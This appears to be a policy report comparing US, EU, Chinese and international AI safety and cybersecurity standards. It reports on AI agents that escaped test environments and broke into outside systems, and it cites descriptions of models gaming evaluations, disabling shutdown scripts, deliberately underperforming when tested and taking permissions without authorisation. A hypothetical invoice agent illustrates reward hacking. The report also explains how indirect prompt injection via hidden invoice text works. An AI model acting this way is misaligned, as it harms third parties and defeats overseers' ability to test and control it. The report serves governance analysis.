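SC 42 has its own project, which may cover some of the same topics. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (May 2026) introduced James Gealy as the leader of a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Gealy works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risks, and previously tested spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus. Gealy also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management and is the second author of the Oxford-led comparison, and is therefore familiar with the gaps in existing standards.

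A preliminary item can lapse before national bodies vote on a full project. The mention of models in the title is still promising, because a standard on model safety could address what the model can do, while a management standard can check how the hospital supplier organises its work. Z/Yen does not say whether the item includes catastrophic risks, but Gealy will probably want it to, given SaferAI's research on how frontier models could worsen cyberattacks.

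If both this item and INCITS 594 become standards, developers might have to follow two similar texts with different thresholds. That would be fragmentation only if neither side accepted evidence prepared for the other. Because the United States also participates in SC 42 through INCITS, the same experts can compare the drafts and remove needless differences before publication.

The other ISO/IEC project, 25870, concerns data elements, meaning the fields in a report, for reporting AI incidents. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, as a newly registered project. If the hospital supplier discovered that a user had obtained advice on growing a virus, the fields might include the model version, the date, the safeguard that failed and any resulting harm. Officials in different countries could then count and compare similar cases.

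A common form would not require anyone to fill it in. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Rivals might use the same form for reports to their own governments long before they were willing to share those reports with each other, especially reports about cyberattacks or weapons.

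Even so, reporting is one of the easier subjects for rivals to agree on, since they can decide what a report should contain without agreeing on how dangerous a model may be. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) similarly suggests that incident response and recovery plans are suitable for standards work that includes both the United States and China, because such work can build trust.

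### Why the United States started its own text

There is little sign that rivalry accelerated the American project. INCITS 594 began more than two years after China proposed the Alibaba-led guide and almost a year after the Commission published the EU's Code. Neither Israni nor Meserole mentioned another country in ANSI's announcement. Meserole's stated reason for the project was that risk management had to keep pace with the technology.

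There is a better case that Americans want to write the world's template. At the Denver summit, Craig Schlenoff, who heads NIST's division for AI research and standards, presented slides that called for "Standards that reinforce US dominance in AI". *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) lists positioning the country to dominate AI technical standards as one of four areas of work. Industry has similar hopes but expresses them in milder language. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the United States as "particularly well positioned to help shape global governance". A finished American text with real thresholds would also be hard to ignore in a committee whose own guide began with blank clauses on controls.

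These are general ambitions, however, and Schlenoff was repeating the government's instructions to NIST, not describing INCITS 594. ANSI has also shared the discussion with its main competitor by publishing a Chinese version of its report on the summit in a newsletter for "Chinese stakeholders" (ANSI, 2026). ANSI may be promoting the American approach, but the translation also gives Chinese experts a chance to object early.

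Domestic needs explain the project better than either form of rivalry. In an August 2026 policy blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks and complained that the federal government was blocking releases on unspecified criteria. Stelling and colleagues observe that legislators increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements. California's law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. But the standards available to them, ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, have no test for catastrophic risk.

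The White House has advised Congress to create no new federal body to regulate AI and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Companies that want a single, predictable set of rules therefore have a strong reason to write it themselves, and would have that reason even if relations with China were friendly. They also want the rules to stay close to what they already do, and any weakness in INCITS 594 is more likely to come from that interest than from a concession to a foreign government.

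Rivalry could still shape how the American delegation uses the text once it exists. If the delegation opposed Gealy's project, arguing that INCITS 594 had made it unnecessary, or offered the American text to SC 42 and resisted changes to it, the wish to control the template would be hindering better safety rules. But a project that began for domestic reasons could give the international committee a head start if the delegation brought the draft to SC 42 early and let other countries improve the thresholds.

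## The growth of AI cybersecurity standards

INCITS and SC 42 are still working on the risks of frontier models, but other committees have already published standards for protecting AI systems from attackers. Since 2024, security standards have outpaced safety standards mainly where several countries have to agree. Overall, there are about as many safety texts as security texts.

### Counting the texts

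To compare both groups fairly, the table below applies the same rule to each. It covers documents that deal explicitly with generative models or agents. NIST, INCITS, ISO/IEC, ETSI (the European standards organisation for telecommunications) or a Chinese government body must have published the document, released a draft or begun work on it between January 2024 and early December 2026. A document counts as a security document if it is mainly about attacks on AI systems, and as a safety document if it is mainly about harm that AI causes, including through misuse. A document's new editions, separate parts and companion guides are counted with it as one.

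Most of the dates for AI security standards come from official pages and catalogues. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes a version history, and ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date of ISO/IEC's guide to attacks on AI. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing cybersecurity risks, exists only as a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST's control overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of security measures to five uses of AI, are less advanced. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper and an outline for one of the five.

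| Stage reached | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Published | NIST taxonomy of attacks (2025; new draft November 2026); ETSI baseline requirements (April 2025; European Standard December 2025); ISO/IEC 27090 (October 2026) | NIST guide to generative AI risks (2024); US practices for AI control incidents (October 2026); TC260 framework (September 2024; revised 2025 and 2026); Chinese requirements for generative AI services (April 2025); Chinese labelling standard (in force September 2025) |
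| Public draft | NIST Cyber AI Profile (December 2025); TC260 on AI browsers (July 2026); TC260 on agent interaction (July 2026) | NIST guide to misuse risks (still a draft in October 2026); NIST guide to measuring uplift (November 2026) |
| Earlier stage | NIST control overlays (August 2025); NIST agent identity project (February 2026); Chinese mandatory standard on agents (July 2026); Chinese international proposal on running models securely (by December 2026) | ISO/IEC TS 25568 (committee draft May 2026); ISO/IEC 42119-8 (April 2026); ISO/IEC 26200 (preliminary in January 2026); INCITS 594 (June 2026) |
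| Total | 10 | 11 |

A slightly different counting rule could put either group clearly ahead. Counting each version of TC260's framework separately would raise the safety total to 13. The security total would rise to 18 if it included each of China's eight documents on connecting agents, which include identity checks but are mainly about compatibility. Some Chinese texts are hard to classify. TC260's January 2026 draft on AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), could belong in either column because its title uses the word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. The count also gives an outline the same weight as ETSI's text, which has 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

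Who wrote the finished texts matters more. All five published safety texts came from American agencies or Chinese authorities, which did not need other countries' consent. ETSI and ISO/IEC, which need agreement among many national bodies, have each published a security standard that covers generative AI, but ISO/IEC's three listed safety projects are unfinished.

One of the three seems to have moved back a stage. This proposal, 26200, combined testing, ethics and compatibility for language models. Voting on it closed on 9 December 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, but seven weeks later ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 26200* listed it as a preliminary item. Either it failed the vote or the committee decided it wasn't ready.

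Security projects are not necessarily quicker once they have begun. ISO/IEC started 27090 in 2022, and it took at least three years and nine months. National bodies finished voting on a committee draft in March 2024 (Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*), and the enquiry draft followed in April 2025 (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025)). Even if the Alibaba-led safety guide comes out a year late, in January 2028, it will have taken less time. In JTC 21, the European AI committee, the draft on risk management went out for enquiry while the one on cybersecurity was still in development.

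### A hidden instruction in an invoice

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its suppliers' invoices and pay them. A fraudster sends one with hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to follow. AI browsers, in which an agent acts on web pages for the user, have the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advised users to give its browser's agent specific instructions, because hidden content can more easily influence an agent that has wide latitude.

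Filters can catch many of these attempts, but an attacker can keep sending invoices. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company therefore also has to limit what the agent can do if an attempt succeeds.

NIST's taxonomy mainly provides a vocabulary for such attacks. The draft of its new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), classifies them by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the invoice fraud, the attacker targets a system in use, wants money, and can put text in front of the agent but needs no knowledge of the model's internal workings. The new edition concentrates on agents and describes ways to reduce the harm, and NIST wants it to inform later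 standards (NIST, 2026).

ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection by name only in the introduction to its text, but several of its requirements help address it. Developers must check and clean inputs. A company that runs an AI agent must give it only the permissions it needs and must log what it does. ETSI recommends but does not require analysing those logs for suspicious behaviour, so a company could conform and still discover an attack months later. If a developer cannot remove a threat, it must warn the companies that run its system, and they must warn their users. This is a sensible rule for prompt injection, which nobody can yet prevent completely.

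In June 2026 Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published an industry guide, not a national standard, for assistant agents. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes safeguards that run from the agent's inputs to its actions. The developer screens inputs for injected instructions, protects the agent's memory from tampering, routes its tool use through a gateway with minimal permissions, and runs it in an isolated environment. A person must approve any operation that moves money, which would stop a fraudulent transfer if that person checked the account number.

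A company could satisfy all three texts with much the same safeguards. The main difference is political, in that the Chinese guide requires an ideological review of content for government uses. It also recommends giving agents an "authoritative" store of knowledge, which may serve Xinhua's business as well as the public, since Xinhua has one to offer.

China's proposal for an international standard covers the same threat on the servers that run a model. According to People's Daily Overseas Edition, it divides threats into those affecting inputs, the running model, outputs and infrastructure. They include context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the background material the model draws on.

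### Why security texts are easier to agree on

Committees writing AI cybersecurity standards could draw on years of earlier security work. ISO/IEC gave 27090 to SC 27, its established subcommittee on information security. Megas and colleagues organised NIST's profile around the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework, so they could concentrate on what AI changes. ETSI built on guidelines from British and American security agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI then turned its technical specification into a European Standard in only eight months. Committees have no comparable set of methods for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities.

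An attack also gives engineers something specific to prevent. They can stage the invoice fraud, count how often the agent pays the wrong account, change a safeguard and count again. Real attacks make this work more urgent. In December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents, as government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure faced more AI-driven attacks (Eddy, 2026, in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

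Customers will also pay for protection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, reports that many organisations delay or abandon agents because they lack strong security standards. In China, the Economic Daily article *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) cites a forecast that the cybersecurity market will exceed 80 billion yuan in 2026. A company that sells agents or security services can therefore expect some return on sending an engineer to a standards committee. It has less to gain from a test for loss of control, which few buyers request.

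Rivals also usually agree that thieves should not be able to take over a payment system. In April 2024, Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent worked with OpenAI and Meta on a method for testing the security of language models (TechNode, 2024). That September, American companies including Microsoft and Google worked with Chinese firms on a standard for AI supply chains (Chen and Feng, 2024, *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu*). A non-profit organisation with UN links published both documents, so they lack the standing of ISO/IEC standards, but they are good evidence that companies on both sides could agree on AI security.

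Finally, "security" is acceptable to governments that dislike "safety", including the current US administration. The America First Policy Institute can support agent-security standards as a way to speed up the use of AI. Safety guidance can also benefit. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes linking its security controls to NIST's draft guide on misuse of powerful models. A company might follow some of that guide's advice because its security department has adopted the overlays, even if NIST never finishes the guide.

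### Stolen weights, hijacked agents and faulty aims

Several kinds of attack can turn a security failure into a safety problem. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it to plan an attack. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights, and access limits that make a model harder to copy through repeated queries. The EU's Code of Practice specifies how capable a thief developers should plan for, but ETSI does not. ETSI also requires developers to record where they obtained public training data, because they may discover only after training that someone tampered with it.

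A hijacked AI agent that controlled a power station or a laboratory could do far more harm than one that could only misdirect a payment to a supplier. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the danger no matter who is giving it orders, so this security measure also improves safety.

The invoice agent can also go wrong without being attacked. If its developer trained it to reduce the number of overdue bills, it might learn to change the due dates because that is easier than getting the bills paid. Every login would be genuine and no outsider would have sent it an instruction, so a company that looked only for attackers could easily miss the problem.

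ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by an information-security consultancy on the standard of the same name, observes that the standard largely disregards accidents such as design flaws and software bugs. It also points out that the standard covers threats to the owner of an AI system, but not to third parties. A customer who asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus isn't attacking it, so protecting the chatbot from attackers doesn't stop this misuse.

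*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, explicitly distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The fraud that used hidden invoice text would not be a control incident, because the agent was following an adversary's instruction. Changing the due dates could be one, as could the 2026 cases in which agents attacked outside systems without being told to.

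The agencies recommend familiar security measures for control incidents, including minimal permissions and restricted network access. They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in those measures. Containing an agent is harder than keeping out a fraudster because the agent already has legitimate access to some of the company's systems.

China may go further in a planned mandatory standard for agents that serve the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) lists "intent deviation" (意图偏离) among the risks behind the project, along with data leaks, excessive permissions and misuse of tools. The term could cover an agent with faulty aims, or only one that misunderstands a request. The planners want requirements that companies can test, but intent deviation will be much harder to test for than a data leak.

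### Software flaws, agents and rivalry

AI found far more software flaws in 2026, but this explains less of the growth in security standards than one might expect. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told Economic Daily that Anthropic's Mythos model had made finding flaws about 100 times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth of what it had been. Zhou has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells protection against such flaws, but guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also reflects concern about AI-driven attacks.

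Most of the security texts in the table, however, are meant to protect AI systems, whereas the surge mainly affects ordinary software. Five of the ten projects also began before 2026. NIST's profile does include a section on "thwarting" attacks by AI, but Megas and colleagues had already drafted it in December 2025.

The spread of agents explains the newer work better than rivalry does. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, and ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) warned that security risks could slow the adoption of agents. In February NIST proposed demonstrating how companies could use products already on sale to identify agents and control their access (Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026)). TC260's July draft on agent interaction also covers identity checks and access control, as well as secure communication (MLex's *China seeks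 views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026)). Companies in both countries were giving agents access to valuable systems, so both governments would have needed such guidance even without a rivalry.

China also let American companies comment on its draft standards. USITO, the American information-technology industry's office in China, asked for comments on TC260's drafts on agents and browsers (USITO, 2026). The consultation lasted only two weeks, which left little time for a detailed reply.

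Rivalry is easier to see in China's planned mandatory standard on agent security. In an article first published in a Chinese telecommunications newspaper, 宜 describes an intensifying contest over technology and standards, calls influence over rules a core part of competitiveness, and presents the standard as a way for China to gain it. This is direct evidence of a competitive motive, and the chance to claim the world's first mandatory standard on agent security probably made the project more attractive. But 宜 also describes real risks and praises the technical ability of China Mobile, a lead drafter that had its own reasons to want the project.

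China Mobile has taken related work to several international bodies. In November 2025, it and CAICT proposed a security benchmark for AI models to the ITU (*Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB*, 2025). In July 2026, four of its engineers submitted a draft with 55 measures of agent security to the IETF (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, 2026). Anyone may submit a draft, and this one doesn't have the IETF's approval. These proposals could be part of a national effort to shape the rules, but a large company seeking customers abroad would do much the same.

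The greatest risk of fragmentation is in the protocols that let agents work together. China's eight documents on connecting agents include a system of identity codes and credentials. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) reports the official argument that existing protocols such as MCP and A2A, both of American origin, are not generally agreed on and do not fully meet industry's needs. If Chinese and Western agents end up with incompatible ways of proving identity, a bank that deals with both will need two sets of identity checks, plus a translator between them that attackers could target.

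## AI agents that left their test environments, under three sets of rules

In July 2026 two American companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

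Chinese, European and American officials all knew about these events, which makes their rules easier to compare than general statements about AI risk would. The comparison is still uneven, because American officials were dealing with their own country's companies, while European and Chinese officials had less to lose by criticising foreign ones.

### Before the test

Suppose a developer is about to test how well an unreleased model can hack. If the developer already offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and reduce that model's risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. In the United States, it can let the government's testing centre examine the new model under a voluntary agreement. In China, it can consult TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also voluntary.

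The stronger checks in all three places apply mainly to models that reach the public. A check timed to a release date would have missed one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework, published 55 days after OpenAI's disclosure, has the closest description of what happened. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. OpenAI had also reported that its models were trying to improve their scores, by looking for the answers to the test. The box also covers models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. TC260 points out that such behaviour makes safety evaluations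 less reliable.

A separate clause covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. According to TC260, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations when an agent has network access and its behavioural limits, isolation and live monitoring are too weak. This is useful for anyone planning a test because it treats the agent's permissions and how well it is confined as parts of one problem.

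TC260 attributes the cases in the first box to industry reports and names neither the companies nor their country. In the same document it accuses "certain countries" of maliciously cutting off AI supplies, so it was clearly willing to criticise the United States. The drafters seem to have treated the escapes as a technical warning rather than an easy chance to embarrass American companies.

### When an agent gets out

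The EU's rules impose the clearest duty to report an escape. The AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". But the Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a break-in at a software company may fall outside it.

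The Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI, which signed it, has a clearer duty than Meta, which did not. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, so the office has presumably heard this criticism.

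OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had not reported two others. In one, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. In the other, agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

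Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The vague wording allows this and leaves the company to judge how serious its own incidents are. Regulators then depend on outsiders to find incidents the company considers minor, as happened with RubyGems.

The main American guidance on such events, the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, is voluntary. OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its models had done. They could contradict the company, but OpenAI chose them and agreed the terms. California law does require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts loss of control as such an incident only when someone dies or is physically injured.

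In its framework, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. These measures outline a reporting system more than they impose a duty on any particular developer. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to report security incidents. A Chinese company hacked by an agent might therefore have to alert the authorities even if the agent's developer did not.

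### The Commission's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wanted to know how companies would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. Other questions covered outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

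OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. Virkkunen described the questions to the scientific panel on 9 October, at a meeting the European Commission had called to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems. The panel's 60 members include two Americans and one Chinese expert, all serving in a personal capacity.

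By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a more cautious spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. Before any fine, a company could see the case file and answer preliminary findings in writing under rules in force since 10 August, which the Future of Life Institute summarises in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

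The AI Office may struggle to do this work quickly. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that few of its staff worked on AI safety. Those staff have to deal with companies that know far more about their own models and can afford long legal disputes.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Article 2(8)). Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that this exclusion covers both companies' tests. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which was never going to be sold. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a university shouldn't need to satisfy a product regulator before running an experiment on its own computers.

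However, under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's systems were real, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well, so the Commission would be unwise to base its case on this exception.

The Commission could argue instead that the companies had failed to assess the risks properly, even though the failure emerged during internal research. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiry described this theory. The argument is stronger for a model already on sale. OpenAI contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, with the "pre-release" prototype. If Sol was available in Europe when the incident happened, OpenAI already had a continuing duty to manage its risks, and running it with reduced safeguards was a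 foreseeable risk.

Before these incidents, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argued that the Act's obligations can apply to researchers too, and warned that the paperwork might obstruct science. Fines pose a similar risk, because a company that expects one for every failure it discovers may look less carefully or disclose less. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. The Commission could reduce this risk by punishing weak confinement or late reporting while giving companies credit for finding and disclosing the problem.

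Rivalry doesn't explain the dispute very well. Both companies are American, but they published the incidents themselves, and according to Constantin the first requests went to leading developers around the world. Lawyers would have the same argument about the exemption if a French model had escaped. A large fine could still start a trade dispute, whatever the reason for it.

### The same hazards in three sets of rules

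The table below extends the comparison to eight kinds of safety content. "Required" means a binding rule written for AI covers the subject, and "advised" means official guidance names it as a risk or recommends preparing for it. The table excludes general laws, such as those against hacking. Clause numbers for China refer to version 3.0 of the framework unless the entry names another text. The "2024 guide" is NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI.

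| Safety content | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Advised: version 1.0, 3.2.2(c), without radiological weapons | Required: Article 55(1)(b); Code, Appendix 1.4 | Advised: 2024 guide, 2.1 |
| Cyber offence | Advised: 2.2.3 | Required: Article 55(1)(b); Code, Appendix 1.4 | Advised: 2024 guide, 2.9 |
| Loss of control | Advised: 1.5 and 2.1.1(d) | Required: Article 55(1)(b); Code, Appendix 1.4 | Advised: October 2026 practices on control incidents |
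| Manipulation | Advised: 2.2.2(c), on robots and emotional manipulation | Required: Article 55(1)(b); Code, Appendix 1.4 | Advised: 2024 guide, 2.7, on emotional entanglement |
| Political content | Required: 2023 generative AI rules, Article 4(1) | Absent | Required only for models that federal agencies buy: Executive Order 14319, section 3 |
| Discrimination | Required: 2023 generative AI rules, Article 4(2) | Required for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest: Article 10 | Advised: 2024 guide, 2.6 |
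| Open-weight models | Advised: 2.1.1(b) | Required if they carry systemic risk: Articles 53(2) and 55 | Advised in draft: NIST guide to misuse risks |
| Supply cut-offs | Advised: 2.1.4(c) | Absent | Advised, whatever the cause: NIST risk framework, Govern 6.2 |

Six of the eight subjects appear in all three systems. The other two, political content and supply cut-offs, are also the most closely tied to national politics. Only the EU has a binding duty on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. China's binding rules are strongest on what a chatbot says, including whether it discriminates.

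The labels make the EU look stricter than it may be in practice, because each company still decides how much systemic risk is acceptable. A Chinese recommendation can also carry more weight than its voluntary status suggests.

Rivalry affects the wording on supply cut-offs. TC260 blames foreign governments for the danger, while NIST blames no one and advises organisations to have contingency plans for failures in other companies' data or AI systems.

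### What comparisons of the texts find

More systematic comparisons of these policies have produced results that seem to conflict. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found considerable common ground. In April 2024 they collected 44 American and Chinese documents, about two-thirds of them Chinese, including government policies, company white papers and papers describing new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals and labelled each relevant passage by risk and by approach to governance, using categories adapted from a database of AI policies.

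They then graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. It was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. Two researchers graded each case independently and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how consistent their grades were. The team deliberately left out international declarations, which makes the result more convincing, because a government has less reason to sound cooperative when it writes for people at home.

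Two documents can overlap strongly on a subject and still differ greatly in what they require. On transparency towards users, Siddiqui and colleagues matched NIST's risk framework with TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services. Both are meant to help users know more about an AI system, but an American company can ignore the NIST framework, while the Chinese requirements were written to support a compulsory registration process. The researchers were looking for subjects that the two governments could usefully discuss, so their grades are less suited to predicting whether one product could satisfy both documents.

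The study also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some continuity, for example in export controls and American involvement in standards. But their finding describes the governments' views in early 2024, before TC260 published its framework and before the agents escaped.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They analysed EU, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a computer to find terms that appeared together within a 15-word window, and linked those that did so more often than chance would suggest. They also included some very common terms that this rule would have dropped.

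They measured the association between two terms x and y with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y),

where p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the terms occur together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose "safety" appears in 10 per cent of windows, "health" in 5 per cent and both in 3 per cent. Chance would predict 0.5 per cent, so they occur together six times as often as expected, and the score is ln 6 / −ln 0.03, or about 0.51.

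Guo and Zhang also measured how many other terms each term was linked to (degree centrality), and whether those terms were themselves well connected (eigenvector centrality). The top results were:

| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
| Best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
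| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude from these patterns that the three powers use the same vocabulary to govern different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that rivalry alone cannot explain it, because each government applies habits it had before it regulated AI.

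The point about habits is persuasive and fits the difference between Chinese content rules and European product law. The word counts are weaker evidence for the rest. The published link scores are consistent with networks of only 50 terms, in which *anquan* is linked to 14 others and the EU's "high risk" to 18, so the leading terms differ by only a few links. "Health and safety" is also a stock phrase in European product law. *Anquan* also means security, so the terms linked to it are bound to differ from those linked to the English word "safety".

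The choice of documents also affects the comparison, because a statute will mention conformity assessment more often than a diplomatic initiative will, however the two governments view AI. Some of Guo and Zhang's predictions failed. They expected *anquan* to appear close to "society" and European "safety" close to "fundamental rights", but neither "society" nor "fundamental rights" is among the five closest terms in the relevant network.

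The escaped agents show that the three powers do have a shared problem to regulate. TC260 describes models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation and bypass safeguards. The American definition of a control incident and the European definition of loss of control cover much the same behaviour. An engineer could design a single test relevant to all three.

### Shared warnings and separate duties

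The governments disagree much more about what should happen after such a test. If the model fell under the systemic-risk rules, European law would require a developer that found its agent could escape to address the risk, and the Commission could eventually fine the developer. The American practices contain much of the same technical advice but no penalty for ignoring it. In China, the consequences would depend on whether regulators made the framework's warning a condition for offering a service.

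American officials can still act forcefully when they see a threat to national security. A June 2026 order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The order led the company to withdraw those models, but it would not have stopped one from escaping during a test at the company, where most users were presumably American.

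Rivalry contributed to that order, but it explains less about the other differences. The EU's reporting duty comes from a law designed to protect people in its market. Domestic politics did much to shape China's content rules and the American preference for voluntary measures.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite American resistance, and that the EU backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety.

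For now, a victim's chance of hearing about an escape depends partly on where the victim is. If an American company's agent entered a hospital's network in Lyon, the developer might have to tell the EU's AI Office, but if the hospital were in Chengdu, none of the rules compared here would clearly require the developer to tell anyone in China.

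## Singapore's testing standard and the middle powers as brokers

For American, Chinese and European officials to accept the same test of an AI model, they would need to agree on how to run it and report the results. Singapore has proposed a standard for this, ISO/IEC 42119-8, and hosted the April 2026 SC 42 meeting where delegates from all three places were due to discuss it. Singapore is a middle power, a country with some influence over AI but little chance of dominating it. The broker thesis holds that middle powers can get rivals to accept safety rules they would refuse from each other. The evidence for this is fairly good on research priorities and testing methods, but no broker has yet got the rivals to agree on a test result that should stop a model's release.

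### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 would standardise

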